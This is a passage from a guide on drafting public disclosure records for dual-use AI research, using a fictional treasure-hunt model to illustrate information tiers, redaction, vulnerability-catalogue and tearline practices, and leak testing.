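Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For the sample question, the minimum is one question with an answer, and full credit also requires stating whether the question is typical of the test. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a candid account of a bad test. The model report itself must contain the information, even if a benchmark's designers have already published it elsewhere.

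The Forum's tiers do not cover several facts about how results were interpreted, such as how many days the safety team had to consider them before release and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. A sceptic would want this information, and it would be of almost no use to an attacker. In one of their invented examples, McCaslin and colleagues describe three of eight team members dissenting from a risk rating, and an outside panel that reviewed their objections and upheld the rating by two votes to one. A disclosure record is a natural place for such facts.

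STREAM also lets developers redact major parts of a sensitive sample question if the remainder still conveys how complex the task is. The paper's example labels the gaps with the kind of material removed and, for longer gaps, the approximate number of words. Developers may omit other sensitive details, such as ways around a model's safeguards, without losing marks. To do so, they must confirm in the report that they gave those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide a statement about them. A general assurance that the developer "consulted outside experts" would not be enough.

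### Where STREAM and the tiers pull apart

STREAM and the Forum's tiers both call for reporting the type of test, the expertise of any human participants and a sample task with the hazardous parts removed. They differ on facts that outsiders need for verification but an attacker could also use.

STREAM requires a report to identify the model versions whatever the result, while the Forum would sometimes withhold a model's name. STREAM also requires a public description of the threat, including the type of actor, the route to misuse and the ability of concern. The Forum reserves "fully specified" threat models for trusted networks but doesn't define how much detail makes one fully specified. A writer can usually satisfy both by publishing a sentence such as "an unskilled cheat, acting alone, uses the model to interpret clues" and keeping the steps for Tier 2. For full credit, STREAM also requires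 a developer to explain how much each test contributed to the overall conclusion. Ranking the tests by importance normally does this without the detailed analysis that the Forum puts in Tier 2.

STREAM and the Forum are harder to reconcile on training data. Testers sometimes fine-tune a model (train it further) for the test. STREAM gives full credit only if the report describes the data or methods they used for this, but the Forum places the specifics of such data in Tier 3, which is not shared even with trusted networks. The description "further training on 400 past clues" might be acceptable under both. Naming the sources of those clues would help a reviewer judge the test, but it would also help a cheat repeat the training.

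The Forum's tiers and STREAM differ largely in whether a team must justify publishing an item or withholding it. The tiers require confidence that an item is safe before it is published, while STREAM requires a reason for leaving it out and an independent party who has seen it. The two can be used together, with STREAM as a checklist of what outsiders need and the tiers as a first estimate of who may see each item.

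### The dispute over enhancement methods

Enhancement methods are the clearest case of detail that could make a model more capable, and the experts in the Forum's discussions could not agree on how to handle them. Testers may give a model better prompts, tools such as web search, further training, or scaffolding (software that organises the model's work on a task). Many evaluators call this elicitation, and anyone who copies the method gets a more capable model.

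The argument for publishing an evaluation's method is that the score means little without it. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, higher limits on time and length, and a choice of the best of five answers. In another of their examples, human experts average 62%. If both examples used the same test, the model would seem worse than an expert without the enhancements and slightly better with them. McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that individual techniques can raise a model's scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. That is a reason to publish such techniques, so that readers can interpret the scores, but also a reason to withhold them from people who hope to misuse the model.

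The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts, but too few for a consensus, wanted enhancement methods to be public, so it placed the methods in Tier 2 with an asterisk. A footnote suggests a compromise in which developers might publish the effort they spent, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as the use of tools, and share further detail only with trusted networks or private recipients. The brief's table confusingly lists "high-level model enhancements" under Tier 2, so the footnote is the better source to cite for the compromise.

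The compromise protects the methods well but gives reviewers little to evaluate. A team may have spent all two hundred hours on one bad idea, and reviewers can't tell from "we gave the model tools" whether the tools worked. McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar complaint from Adler, who observed in 2025 that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than the type of data and methods involved. A team could improve on the compromise by stating how many approaches it tried and whether the score was still rising when it stopped. If it was, readers should treat the score as a lower bound. Disclosing this reveals no technique, though an attacker could infer that more effort might raise the score further.

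Government AI institutes want evaluators to keep thorough notes on elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of such institutes, advises evaluators who refine a test as they go to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These notes help to expose mistakes, because weak elicitation can hide an ability and elicitation that fits the test too closely can exaggerate one. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed that evaluators should describe the elicitation for each test, but it listed what to share and what to withhold as an open question.

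For a hazardous ability, the most workable arrangement is probably to give an independent reviewer the full notes and to publish the general principles and how much effort went into testing. The reviewer then states publicly whether the testers tried hard enough. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this kind of statement where testers could demonstrate their rigour only by revealing sensitive details, and it is compatible with Tier 2. The public still has to trust the reviewer, so the record should name the reviewer and any ties to the developer.

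### A ladder that separates evidence from capability

In July 2026, Navaie proposed a four-level disclosure ladder for research on AI safety:

- **L0, public:** code, data where the law permits, the software that runs the tests, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties.
- **L1, public with redactions:** public material without sensitive prompts, attack details or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The team records its reasons.
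- **L2, controlled access:** sensitive material for vetted outsiders who will repeat the work or try to break it.
- **L3, delayed release:** a public statement now that the material exists and why the team is holding it back, with release once the risks have fallen or safeguards exist.

Navaie's central idea is that a team can be open about its evidence without handing over the capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but not how they make the drug. The hunt team could likewise publish its test plan, success rate and number of failed attempts while withholding the trained model.

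The levels don't form a single scale. L0 and L2 concern who may see the material, L1 concerns its form, and L3 concerns time. The hunt model could be at L2 for researchers this year and at L3 for everyone else, and a record should then give both levels. No level covers material that the team never intends to release. This puts useful pressure on the team, because Navaie's standard requires it to list what it withheld, justify the decision, give others a way to seek access and set a condition for reconsidering. A committee with named members would approve each restriction.

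Navaie uses the same levels for information hazards and commercial secrets, so a reader can't tell from "L2" alone which of them applies. Readers may also confuse these levels with the Forum's numbered tiers. The Forum's Tier 3 material is for a few parties only, while Navaie's L3 material should eventually become public.

### Advice from organisations that test models

Canada's AI safety institute also treats openness as the default. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), recommends sharing at least five kinds of information: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The limits include statistical uncertainty. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another that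 answers 87 correctly may not be better. Publishing the interval can prevent a false conclusion without helping an attacker.

The Canadian guidance recommends substitutes for withheld material. Evaluators should explain how they created and validated a hazardous dataset instead of releasing it, and perhaps add artificial examples. When attacks on a model succeed, they should publish only a general description of the test and send the details to the developer or a suitable government institute.

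ISED also recommends withholding some harmless test questions. Once questions are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and a high score then shows only that a model has seen the answers. Evaluators still disagree about how many questions to withhold. The Canadian institute suspects the proportion must be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. A record should state when questions were withheld to keep them out of training data, because readers may otherwise assume the questions were dangerous.

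Developers should receive some sensitive material but not all of it. ISED treats them as a separate audience who may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests. It reports summary scores so that a company can't train its model for particular tasks, and it keeps another set of tasks that no outside organisation sees. A tier should therefore name its recipients, since "trusted parties" could wrongly include the company whose model is being tested.

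SecureBio commits to disclosing in its public reports which tests it ran, the scaffolds, tools and settings it used, the results, and its access to the model. This goes further on enhancement methods than the Forum's compromise, although SecureBio makes exceptions for hazardous information and protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by consulting a reference set called BioTIER, or representatives of universities, civil society and governments, or both. Two of STREAM's authors work at SecureBio, so SecureBio's practice isn't independent support for the STREAM standard.

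Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they are not allowed to conceal poor results. SecureBio also states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. Any team could do the same with a sentence such as "The redactions do not affect our conclusion that the model solves one clue in four."

### Usual tiers for common items

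The suggestions below are a starting point for deciding which information about tests of potentially hazardous abilities should be public, shared or withheld. "Shared" information is available to vetted experts, and "withheld" information is available only to a few named parties.

| Item | Usual tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research question, general field and type of test | Public | Readers need them to understand the work, and broad terms rarely point to a particular harm |
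| Main result and its uncertainty | Public; only the risk level if the details are hazardous | A claim that an ability is absent needs the most supporting detail |
| Model name and version | Public, unless this would expose an unfixed vulnerability | Others need it to repeat the test or apply the result |
| Sample task | Public, with redactions or an artificial example | It shows how difficult and relevant the test is |
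| Threat model | Summary public; full version shared | The summary explains the purpose of the test, while the steps could guide an attacker |
| Enhancement methods | Effort and general principles public; details shared | Reviewers need the details to interpret a score, but copying them improves a model |
| Data used for fine-tuning | Withheld; brief description public if safe | Someone could use the data to recreate the ability |
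| Trained model with a hazardous ability | Shared under an agreement, or withheld | Anyone who has the model can use the ability without repeating the research |
| Private test questions and answers | Withheld; sometimes shared with other evaluators | They may be hazardous, and developers could train models on them |
| Unfixed vulnerability | Withheld from all but those who can fix it or manage the risk | Early publication helps attackers; wider release can follow a fix |
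| Conflicts of interest, dissent and time allowed for review | Public | They help readers judge the conclusion and are of almost no use to an attacker |

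## Writing the public record

Once each item has a tier, someone has to write the public text. The writer has usually seen everything, including the parts that must stay private, which makes it hard to avoid revealing them. The drafting methods below make this easier. The examples come from the treasure hunt, and capital letters in square brackets replace details that a real team would protect.

### Start from a blank page

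Copying the internal report and deleting the hazardous passages is the quickest way to produce a public version, but the remaining text often reveals what the writer removed, because sentences depend on one another. After deletions, a passage from the hunt team's report might read, "We tried [DELETED], which failed on clues that don't rhyme, so we added [DELETED] and then found most of the prizes." A cheat learns from this that rhyme matters and that there is a fix for clues that don't rhyme. A writer who starts from scratch would write something like, "The team tried several ways of training the model and withholds the details of all of them."

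The writer puts the internal report away, lists the questions that readers will ask and answers them one at a time. US intelligence analysts get similar advice in *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees their agencies. They should decide before publication whether they are writing for a specific customer or a general audience. If similar information of similar credibility exists at several levels of secrecy, they should use the least secret version. The hunt team could do the same by taking the number of clues from the organisers' printed programme instead of its own annotated file.

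A newly written public version can drift from the original, usually by becoming vaguer. The directive therefore requires the two to match in their facts, judgements, levels of confidence and language about probability. If the internal report concludes that a cheat would probably succeed, writers can't soften this to "might conceivably succeed" in the public version. A colleague who has read both should compare them before release.

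Redacting the original still makes sense where readers need its exact wording. The European Commission (2021) publishes a public version of each entire antitrust decision. Its guidance covers what companies may ask it to remove, what it removes on its own initiative and how they settle disagreements. Lawyers will argue over the wording of such a decision for years. Few readers have as much need for the exact wording of a research team's internal documents, although a team might publish a redacted version of its review panel's formal ruling.

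### Name the kind, give the total, report the decision

A writer can usually name the class of a withheld item instead of the item itself. For example, "We withheld riverside-bench-finder" becomes "We withheld one trained model." As with a risk category, the class should fit many possible items without becoming meaningless. "One digital file" would be too broad, since it could mean a trained model or a spreadsheet.

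Revealing words tend to slip in when the writer has to invent a phrase each time, and a fixed list of classes removes that need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing a form for reporting flaws in AI systems. For the most sensitive reports, some suggested limiting or removing free text so that people could choose only from set options. A hunt team's list might contain trained models, training data, test questions, prompts, tuning settings, code and passages of method.

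Results need similar treatment, because a sentence such as "The model solved the clue about [PLACE] at once but failed on the one about [OTHER PLACE]" would show a cheat which clues to feed it. A total, such as "The model solved 31 of 120 clues", avoids this but can mislead honest readers. Suppose the model solved 19 of the 24 clues about one type of place (79%) and only 12 of the other 96 (12.5%). The overall rate of 26% describes neither group. The writer can correct the impression by adding that success varied widely between types of clue, without saying which type the model solved most often.

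Sometimes even the total is too sensitive to publish, and the writer gives a range instead, such as "between 20% and 30%". The team should fix the ranges before the test so that nobody can choose boundaries that make the result look better. It should also explain that the published range is not a confidence interval. For 31 successes in 120 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 34%, so a reader who confused the two would think the measurement more precise than it was.

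The public record of a test needs to show that the test happened and what the team did as a result. The internal version might be: "We gave a volunteer the model and [PROMPT], she entered the clue as [FORMAT], and she found the prize [NUMBER] minutes later." The public version could be: "On 2 March 2026 a volunteer with no programming experience used the model to find a practice prize, and the panel decided to withhold the model." The public version omits the steps but keeps the volunteer's inexperience because it explains the decision. If a test changed nothing, the writer should mention that too.

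### Mark each gap and keep the rest elsewhere

Readers can't question an omission they don't know about. The sentence "The team tuned the model and measured its success" doesn't show that two pages are missing. A better version states how much was withheld, what it was and why: "The team tuned the model [two pages withheld: tuning settings; they could help someone build a similar model] and measured its success."

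Regulators in other fields already ask companies to mark and explain their redactions. *Annex 5.1 Confidentiality*, from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, requires a company that claims confidentiality to make its deletions visible, with a label such as "business secret" where readers need one. The company must also fully justify the claim and meaningfully describe what it removed. A label alone is therefore not enough, and a developer with a legal duty to explain its redactions may have to provide even more.

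The reasons can come from a short list. ISED accepts withholding details of a test if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the test's validity. A team would probably need to add commercial confidentiality and personal privacy to the list. If two reasons apply to one item, the marker should list both.

The withheld matter belongs in a separate annex with its own access controls. The public record should say "Annex 7QK, held by the panel secretary, contains the tuning settings" rather than "The settings were [SETTINGS]; please don't pass these on." The identifier should be arbitrary, because "Annex Riverside" would reveal as much as the file name the writer removed. The annex should carry the same identifier and its own version and date, so that an inspector can confirm that the two documents belong together.

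Longpre and colleagues' system similarly gives developers the full technical details of a flaw but passes only public information to incident databases. For illegal material, the child-safety organisations they consulted recommended sending the evidence to the proper authorities and a separate, sanitised report to the system. Writing two documents from the start means nobody has to remember to remove sensitive details before forwarding one.

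### What entries in a vulnerability catalogue can teach

Computer security has a long-established model for short public entries about dangerous things. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, give each vulnerability an identifier and publish a record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August, require each record to contain at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the vulnerability, a prose description and a link to at least one public source. Writers should choose the type from a shared list, the Common Weakness Enumeration.

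The CVE Program's *Key Details Phrasing* provides sentence templates for describing a vulnerability. One template lists the type of vulnerability, the component, the product and version, the attacker, the impact and the means of attack. An invented entry could read: "CVE-1900-0001: Missing login check in the results page of Town Hunt Organiser 2.1 allows remote attackers to read team names via unspecified vectors." (The program reserves numbers beginning CVE-1900 for examples so that they aren't mistaken for real entries.) Users of the software can tell from this sentence that the problem concerns them, but not how to exploit it.

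The guide also explains how much detail to include. A description is meant to let people find a particular vulnerability in the catalogue or confirm that it isn't there. They can't do this if the description has too little detail. Too much detail obscures what distinguishes the vulnerability and gives the writer more chances to make mistakes. A disclosure record has a different purpose, but its writer can apply the same test by asking what a reader would do with each detail.

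Record writers could also borrow the CVE rules on corrections. An organisation that rejects a published CVE record must explain why, and one that marks a record as disputed must include an explanation. Since August 2026, an organisation that can't yet determine a vulnerability's type or cause may publish the record without it, but must add it once it knows enough.

*Key Details Phrasing* recommends "unspecified impact" and "via unspecified vectors" where the writer lacks the information. This wording is not worth copying in a disclosure record, because readers need to know whether the team never found something out or is withholding it. Writers can use the short labels "not tested", "not known" and "withheld" instead.

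A CVE entry can be brief because its details are normally public elsewhere. The CVE Program requires a public source to exist by the time the record appears, and the record may not be the first public disclosure of the vulnerability. Organisations may provide further information under access controls, but only in addition to what they make public. For a withheld model, by contrast, the disclosure record may be the only thing the public ever sees, so it has to include the reasons for withholding the model, the reviewers and the date of the next review, none of which a CVE entry needs.

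A CVE entry also describes a weakness in a product, and much hazardous machine learning research involves no such weakness. The hunt model, for example, works as its makers intended. NVIDIA, a company that sells AI hardware and software, argues that assigning a CVE entry to an individual model is usually a mistake because the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses it. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, but the CVE Program's own AI working group likewise found that most issues arise in applications of models, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. Machine learning is still eligible for the catalogue, because the rules forbid organisations to decide solely on the type of technology.

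The standard CVE fields fit model flaws badly. Longpre and colleagues point out that models behave probabilistically and so don't divide neatly into exploited and unexploited states. Many run as online services whose users can't see which version they are using, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the developer makes a change. The field for the fixed version then has no obvious entry. A disclosure record should therefore give the date of the test as well as the model's name.

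A CVE entry establishes that a vulnerability exists but doesn't show whether an organisation should deal with it first, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable explained at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Users look elsewhere for that ranking. A disclosure record has no industry of analysts to provide one, so it must include its own risk category and decision.

### What releasable intelligence summaries can teach

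Intelligence agencies need people to act on reports that those people are not allowed to read. They use tearlines for this, named after the line on the page below which an author puts the part that can go to a wider audience. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, defines tearlines as portions of a report that give the substance of a more secret one without identifying "sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". A local police chief can then prepare for a threat without learning who reported it.

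For the hunt, the full report might read: "[NAME], who helps to paint the signs, heard that a team plans to follow the organisers' van on Saturday." Below the line, the author would write: "A team may try to follow organisers on Saturday. Credibility of the source: undetermined." The directive requires such a label, either "undetermined" or "potentially credible", for certain reports of domestic threats. A disclosure record could also grade its evidence, for example by stating that a result comes from the team alone or that a panel member has repeated the test.

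Under the directive, recipients can ask for a tearline on material that an earlier one left out, and can propose the wording. The agency should normally answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. It must justify a refusal, which the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. If the agency changes its view of a source's credibility, it must tell those who received the tearline. A named contact, a deadline for replies and a promise to announce corrections would improve most disclosure records.

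A tearline reveals an agency's conclusion and hides how the agency reached it, an approach that suits machine learning poorly. In a dual-use study, the conclusion may itself be the hazard, since a cheat benefits from knowing that the model works. Sceptics also often need the method to check the conclusion. A police chief reading a tearline can rely on an agency with trained analysts and a duty to correct its mistakes, while readers of a research record may never have heard of the team. A withheld method therefore needs a named independent reviewer.

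Tearlines and public records also have different audiences. A tearline often goes to a less restricted audience without becoming public, and its writers have some idea who will read it. Anyone can read a public record, including the people it is meant to hinder, so a sentence that is safe in a bulletin to the hunt's stewards may be unsafe on the hunt's website.

### A release statement from October 2026

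Researchers can also put a release statement in the article itself. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how AI search tools come to cite ordinary web posts in their answers. They acknowledge in one paragraph that someone could use their work for manipulation. They will not release their templates for generating content or "other tooling that would directly lower the barrier for misuse". They may release aggregate measurements and evaluation materials that can't be used operationally, "after review", so that others can verify the findings.

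Liu and colleagues give three reasons for publishing: companies already sell this kind of manipulation, the measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is. The first is stronger than the usual excuse that somebody else will publish soon, because it concerns an existing trade, and the statement directs readers to the evidence in the paper. The second is a forecast, supported by the argument that defenders could use the figures to set priorities while manipulators can already buy the know-how. But Liu and colleagues describe their suggested defences as untested, so the benefit depends partly on remedies that may not work. The third supports publishing measurements and has no bearing on tools, which is consistent with what they decided.

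The statement is well drafted in several ways. The phrase "content-generation templates" identifies a class of material without describing any of the templates, and the statement gives the reason for leaving them out. It also divides the material by use, so the tools can be protected without withholding the measurements.

The commitments are much weaker. "May release" commits the researchers to nothing, and the statement doesn't specify who will carry out the review, when, or by what standard, or set a date for reconsidering the withheld tools. "Other tooling" is also open-ended. The paper describes one program for collecting citations and another for publishing and tracking test posts, and a reader can't tell whether the first counts as a hazardous tool or as evaluation material that might be released later. A complete account would also mention that the study's 120 questions are already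 public, a fact that appears only in an appendix.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues are more specific. They report that they informed all ten search platforms of their findings and name the six that acknowledged this, but they give no dates. In an appendix, they replace the names of real travel destinations with asterisks "for ethics reasons". Readers can see that something is missing and what kind of word it was, but "ethics" could cover almost anything. If the reason was to avoid spreading false claims about real places, saying so would be more informative.

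Adding a few lines would fix most of this without helping a manipulator: "Content templates: withheld; [BODY] will reconsider on [DATE]. Program for collecting citations: [DECISION]. Aggregate measurements: [BODY] will decide by [DATE]."

### A worked example

The example begins with a fictional note that the hunt's project lead wrote for colleagues the day after the panel met:

> Internal note, 4 March 2026. The model solved 31 of 120 test clues. It got 19 of the 24 about [TYPE OF PLACE] but only 12 of the other 96. The best run used [TUNING SETTINGS] and [FILE NAME], which matches 400 past clues to their hiding places. On Monday a volunteer who can't program found the practice prize in [TIME] by [STEPS]. [NAME] from the panel reran the clue test the same day and got the same score. The panel met yesterday and rated the article A and everything else B. [NAME] wanted to keep the code from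 the organisers too, but the other two disagreed. I've told the organisers about [WEAKNESS]. The model is on [MACHINE]; ask [NAME] for the password. The hunt's sponsor paid for the computer time. We should review all this again before next year's hunt.

The finished record fills the six basic fields and adds others that the case requires. The left-hand column can serve as a template.

| Field | Published entry |
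|---|---|
| Record and version | Record 7QK, version 1, published 10 March 2026 |
| Work covered | A study of whether a model can guess a prize's location from the organisers' clues |
| Risk category | Article: Category A (could not spoil an event). Code, trained model, dataset and methods pages: Category B (could spoil one event). Town Hunt Scheme, 2026 version. Rated 3 March 2026. No safeguards assumed |
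| Review status | Complete, 3 March 2026, Hunt Fairness Panel (three members, none from the project team). One member would also have withheld the code from organisers |
| Main result | The model solved 31 of 120 test clues (26%; 95% confidence interval 19% to 34%). Success varied widely between types of clue |
| Test that informed the decision | On 2 March 2026 a volunteer with no programming experience found a practice prize with the model. The panel decided to withhold it |
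| Release decision | Article: public from 10 March 2026. Code: available to hunt organisers under agreement. Trained model, dataset and two pages of methods: withheld from everyone except the project lead and the panel |
| Reasons for withholding | Model: anyone could use it to find a prize. Dataset (400 past clues with hiding places) and methods pages (tuning settings): either could help someone build a similar model |
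| What outsiders cannot check | Nobody outside the team and panel can repeat the test. A panel member repeated it on 2 March 2026 and obtained the same total |
| Parties informed | Hunt organisers, 4 March 2026 |
| Controlled annex | Annex 7QK, version of 4 March 2026, held by the panel secretary |
| Responsible people | Project lead (research); panel chair (decision); panel secretary (questions and requests, with a reply within 14 days) |
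| Funding and interests | The hunt's sponsor paid for computing. No panel member has ties to the sponsor |
| Re-evaluation date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the organisers change how they write clues. The panel will decide and publish the outcome as version 2 |

The writer kept the overall score unchanged because readers can't learn anything about a particular clue from it. The breakdown moved to the annex because a cheat could use it to see where the model works best. The sentence about variation replaces the breakdown and keeps the public version consistent with the full one. The note had no confidence interval, so the writer calculated one to stop readers from making too much of a small test.

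The writer replaced the file's name with "dataset" and the specific settings with "tuning settings". She or he kept the number of past clues because it helps a researcher judge the work and is no use to someone who doesn't have the clues. The account of the volunteer's test still mentions the volunteer's inexperience but omits the time and the steps, because both would help a cheat plan and readers can understand the panel's decision without them.

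The public record replaces "Monday", "yesterday" and "before next year's hunt" with calendar dates, which will still be clear to someone reading it in 2028. For the last of these, it also includes a condition for an earlier review and the body that would carry it out. It adds the name and version of the scheme to "A" and "B", with a description and a statement about safeguards.

The public record includes the panel's disagreement because readers should know that the decision about the code was contested. It omits the dissenter's name because a member who expects publicity may keep quiet next time. The entry on the organisers gives only the date the team informed them. Adding that they were informed of a weakness would have been accurate, but it would have prompted cheats to look for the weakness before anyone had fixed it.

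The public record omitted the machine and the password, with no marker to show the omission. Markers are for research material that a reader might reasonably expect to see, and storage arrangements were not part of the research. A marker such as "Location of the model withheld" would only have led readers to guess.

The writer also had to find out whether the panel was independent of the team, whether its members had ties to the sponsor, and who would answer questions and how quickly. The project lead, writing for colleagues, had no reason to include these details. The entry on what outsiders can't check was also new. It is the least flattering part of the record, so a writer working only from the note would probably leave it out. In a real record, the entry for responsible people would contain names, or the address of an office that will still exist at the re-evaluation date.

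### The safe but useless version

A nervous team might have published this instead:

> This project may have dual-use implications. After a thorough review, we have withheld some materials in line with best practice. We will continue to review this decision and welcome input from interested parties.

Neither a cheat nor a legitimate reader would learn anything from this statement. An organiser entitled to the code wouldn't know that it exists. An editor couldn't tell whether the reviewers were independent or were the project lead and a friend. "Certain materials" could mean one file or the entire study, and "best practice" doesn't name a scheme that a reader could look up. The team invites interested parties to engage but gives no address. Reed and colleagues argue that fuller public reporting lets more experts suggest improvements to a test, but experts reading this statement wouldn't know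 that the team ran one.

The promise to "keep this decision under review" is the worst part because it has no date, so the team can never break it. If the record gave a review date of 1 March 2027, anyone could write to the panel secretary the next day and ask what the panel decided.

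## Testing a draft for leaks and for empty statements

Even a writer who follows all the drafting advice can publish a record that leaks withheld material or that nobody can check. Writers who know the withheld material are likely to miss both faults, because they barely notice hints and fill in vague sentences from memory. The team therefore needs other people to read the draft before release.

### How a record leaks indirectly

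The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses the term "mosaic or jigsaw effect" for what happens when facts that are harmless separately become revealing in combination. Suppose the hunt team writes in its record that success varied by type of clue, and advertises on its website for a student who knows the river paths, while the project lead is giving a public talk on rhyme. None of these facts reveals where a prize is, but together they suggest which clues the model solves and how.

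Readers can compare two versions of a record to work out something that neither version states. Suppose version 1 reports that the model solved 31 of 120 clues, while version 2 leaves out one type of clue and reports 12 of 96. A reader can subtract to find that the model solved 19 of the 24 omitted clues (31 − 12 and 120 − 96), which is the result the writer had moved to the controlled annex. Before publishing a new version, the team should compare it with all the old ones, since readers may have kept copies.

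Public files often contain more than their authors intended. The preprint server arXiv publishes the source files of most papers as well as the finished pages. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.7 million submissions with such files up to the end of 2025. They found comments, metadata or unused files nearly unique to the submission in 88% of cases. Most of this material is probably harmless, but it included 74 complete code repositories with editing histories, and links to shared documents that exposed confidential reviews and survey data. One team had removed valid access tokens in a later version of its paper, but anyone could still download the earlier version.

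Expertise did not prevent leaks. Computer science papers had more hidden material than papers in other fields, and security papers had even more. Pennekamp and colleagues also found that cleaning tools were unreliable, and that 269 submissions used software packages to redact text even though the submissions' source files were public. The advice to write a public record from a blank page therefore applies to its files too. A code repository normally keeps old versions, so a team that deletes a sensitive file should publish a new repository without the history.

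References, like file names, can reveal a method that the text never mentions. If a record on the treasure hunt cites three handbooks on rhyme, a cheat will guess that the method involves rhyme. Overly precise figures can also leak information. Reporting that the volunteer walked for 11 minutes and 40 seconds lets a cheat estimate fairly closely how far the practice prize is from the start, while "less than an hour" would be just as useful to most readers.

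Blacking out a word still shows its size and position. Letters in most fonts differ in width, so a reader can rule out words that would not fit the gap. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) examined 11 tools for redacting PDF files. Two left the text underneath the black box, where anyone could copy it, and the others preserved at least the approximate width of the missing words. Turning the page into an image reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. These tools may have improved since. A writer can avoid the problem by retyping the sentence with a standard marker such as [PLACE], whatever the length of the original. For long passages, "two pages withheld" is safe enough because countless texts would fit.

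A marker still shows where something is missing. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system for hiding personal data from AI models. It reports a small trial of 100 queries in which an AI attacker recovered 1.53% of the values behind visible placeholders and none of those the system had replaced with realistic substitutes. Visible markers remain the better choice for a disclosure record, because the advantage of substitutes is small and they would fill the record with false statements.

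### The leak test

Organisations that publish anonymised data face a similar problem. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells them to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. This person is reasonably competent, can search the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who might know more. The guidance now lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely sources. Organisations need to consider only attacks that are reasonably likely, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available. The guidance is under review after a change in the law.

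A team can adapt this test to a disclosure record:

1. Before the test, the team lists privately what the draft must not reveal.
2. It chooses a reader who knows the field but has not seen the work. For very hazardous research, the reader should also be someone the team would trust with the answer.
3. The reader has a fixed time, perhaps a day, to combine the draft with anything public, including the article, the code, earlier versions and the team's talks.
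4. The reader writes down each inference, its sources and a level of confidence. Readers should stop once they see that they could work out something hazardous, without going on to do it.
5. The team compares the inferences with its private list, revises the draft and logs each outcome. It does not tell the reader which inferences were correct.
6. If the changes are large, a new reader repeats the test, because the first one cannot forget the old draft.

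The ICO allows an organisation to use its own staff, an outside body or both for the test. Outsiders may know about sources and techniques that the staff have overlooked. For a disclosure record, a colleague from another project may be good enough for a low-risk item, if they have not already heard about the work.

The test should be stricter about guesses than the regulator's. The ICO does not treat the mere possibility of an educated guess about someone's identity as a data protection risk, even if the guess turns out to be right. But a cheat with a good guess about a hiding place can check it by looking there. The reader should therefore include guesses and mark them as such.

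The log for the treasure hunt might look like this:

| Reader's inference | Source | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does best on one type of clue | Separate totals for two years, compared with the organisers' published clues | High | Correct; the team now gives a single total |
| The team tuned the model to recognise rhyme | A comment in the article's source files | High | Correct; the team rebuilt the files without comments |
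| The practice prize was near the bandstand | A newspaper photograph from the same day | Medium | Correct but harmless, because the organisers will not reuse the site; no change |
| The dataset includes this year's clues | The phrase "all available clues" | Low | Wrong; the team now writes "400 past clues" |

The last entry shows why wrong inferences are worth recording. Vague wording had made the dataset seem more dangerous than it was, and the correction revealed nothing sensitive. But the team has to be careful with public denials. If it denies only the wrong guesses, readers will learn to treat silence as confirmation.

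The log lists leaks, so it belongs in the controlled annex. The public record needs only a sentence such as "A reader from outside the project tested the draft for leaks on 6 March 2026, and the team revised it."

### What the leak test can miss

One reader with a day may miss what a determined group would find in a month. A clean result therefore shows only that this reader, with these sources and tools, found nothing. The available sources also change over time. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released statistics about a programme for three years and refused to release them in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, and press reports had made them easier to identify.

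AI tools have made it much cheaper to combine sources. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents searched the web and correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names they offered were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to lower cost, since a skilled person could have used the same clues. They also warn that these users were probably easier to find than people who wanted to stay hidden, because they had publicly linked their accounts to their real names.

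Another of their experiments is closer to testing a disclosure record. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agents tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the identifications correct, though nobody can fully verify this. An earlier study had identified participants in the same interviews by matching their projects to published papers. Someone could try to match a record's description of a withheld project in the same way.

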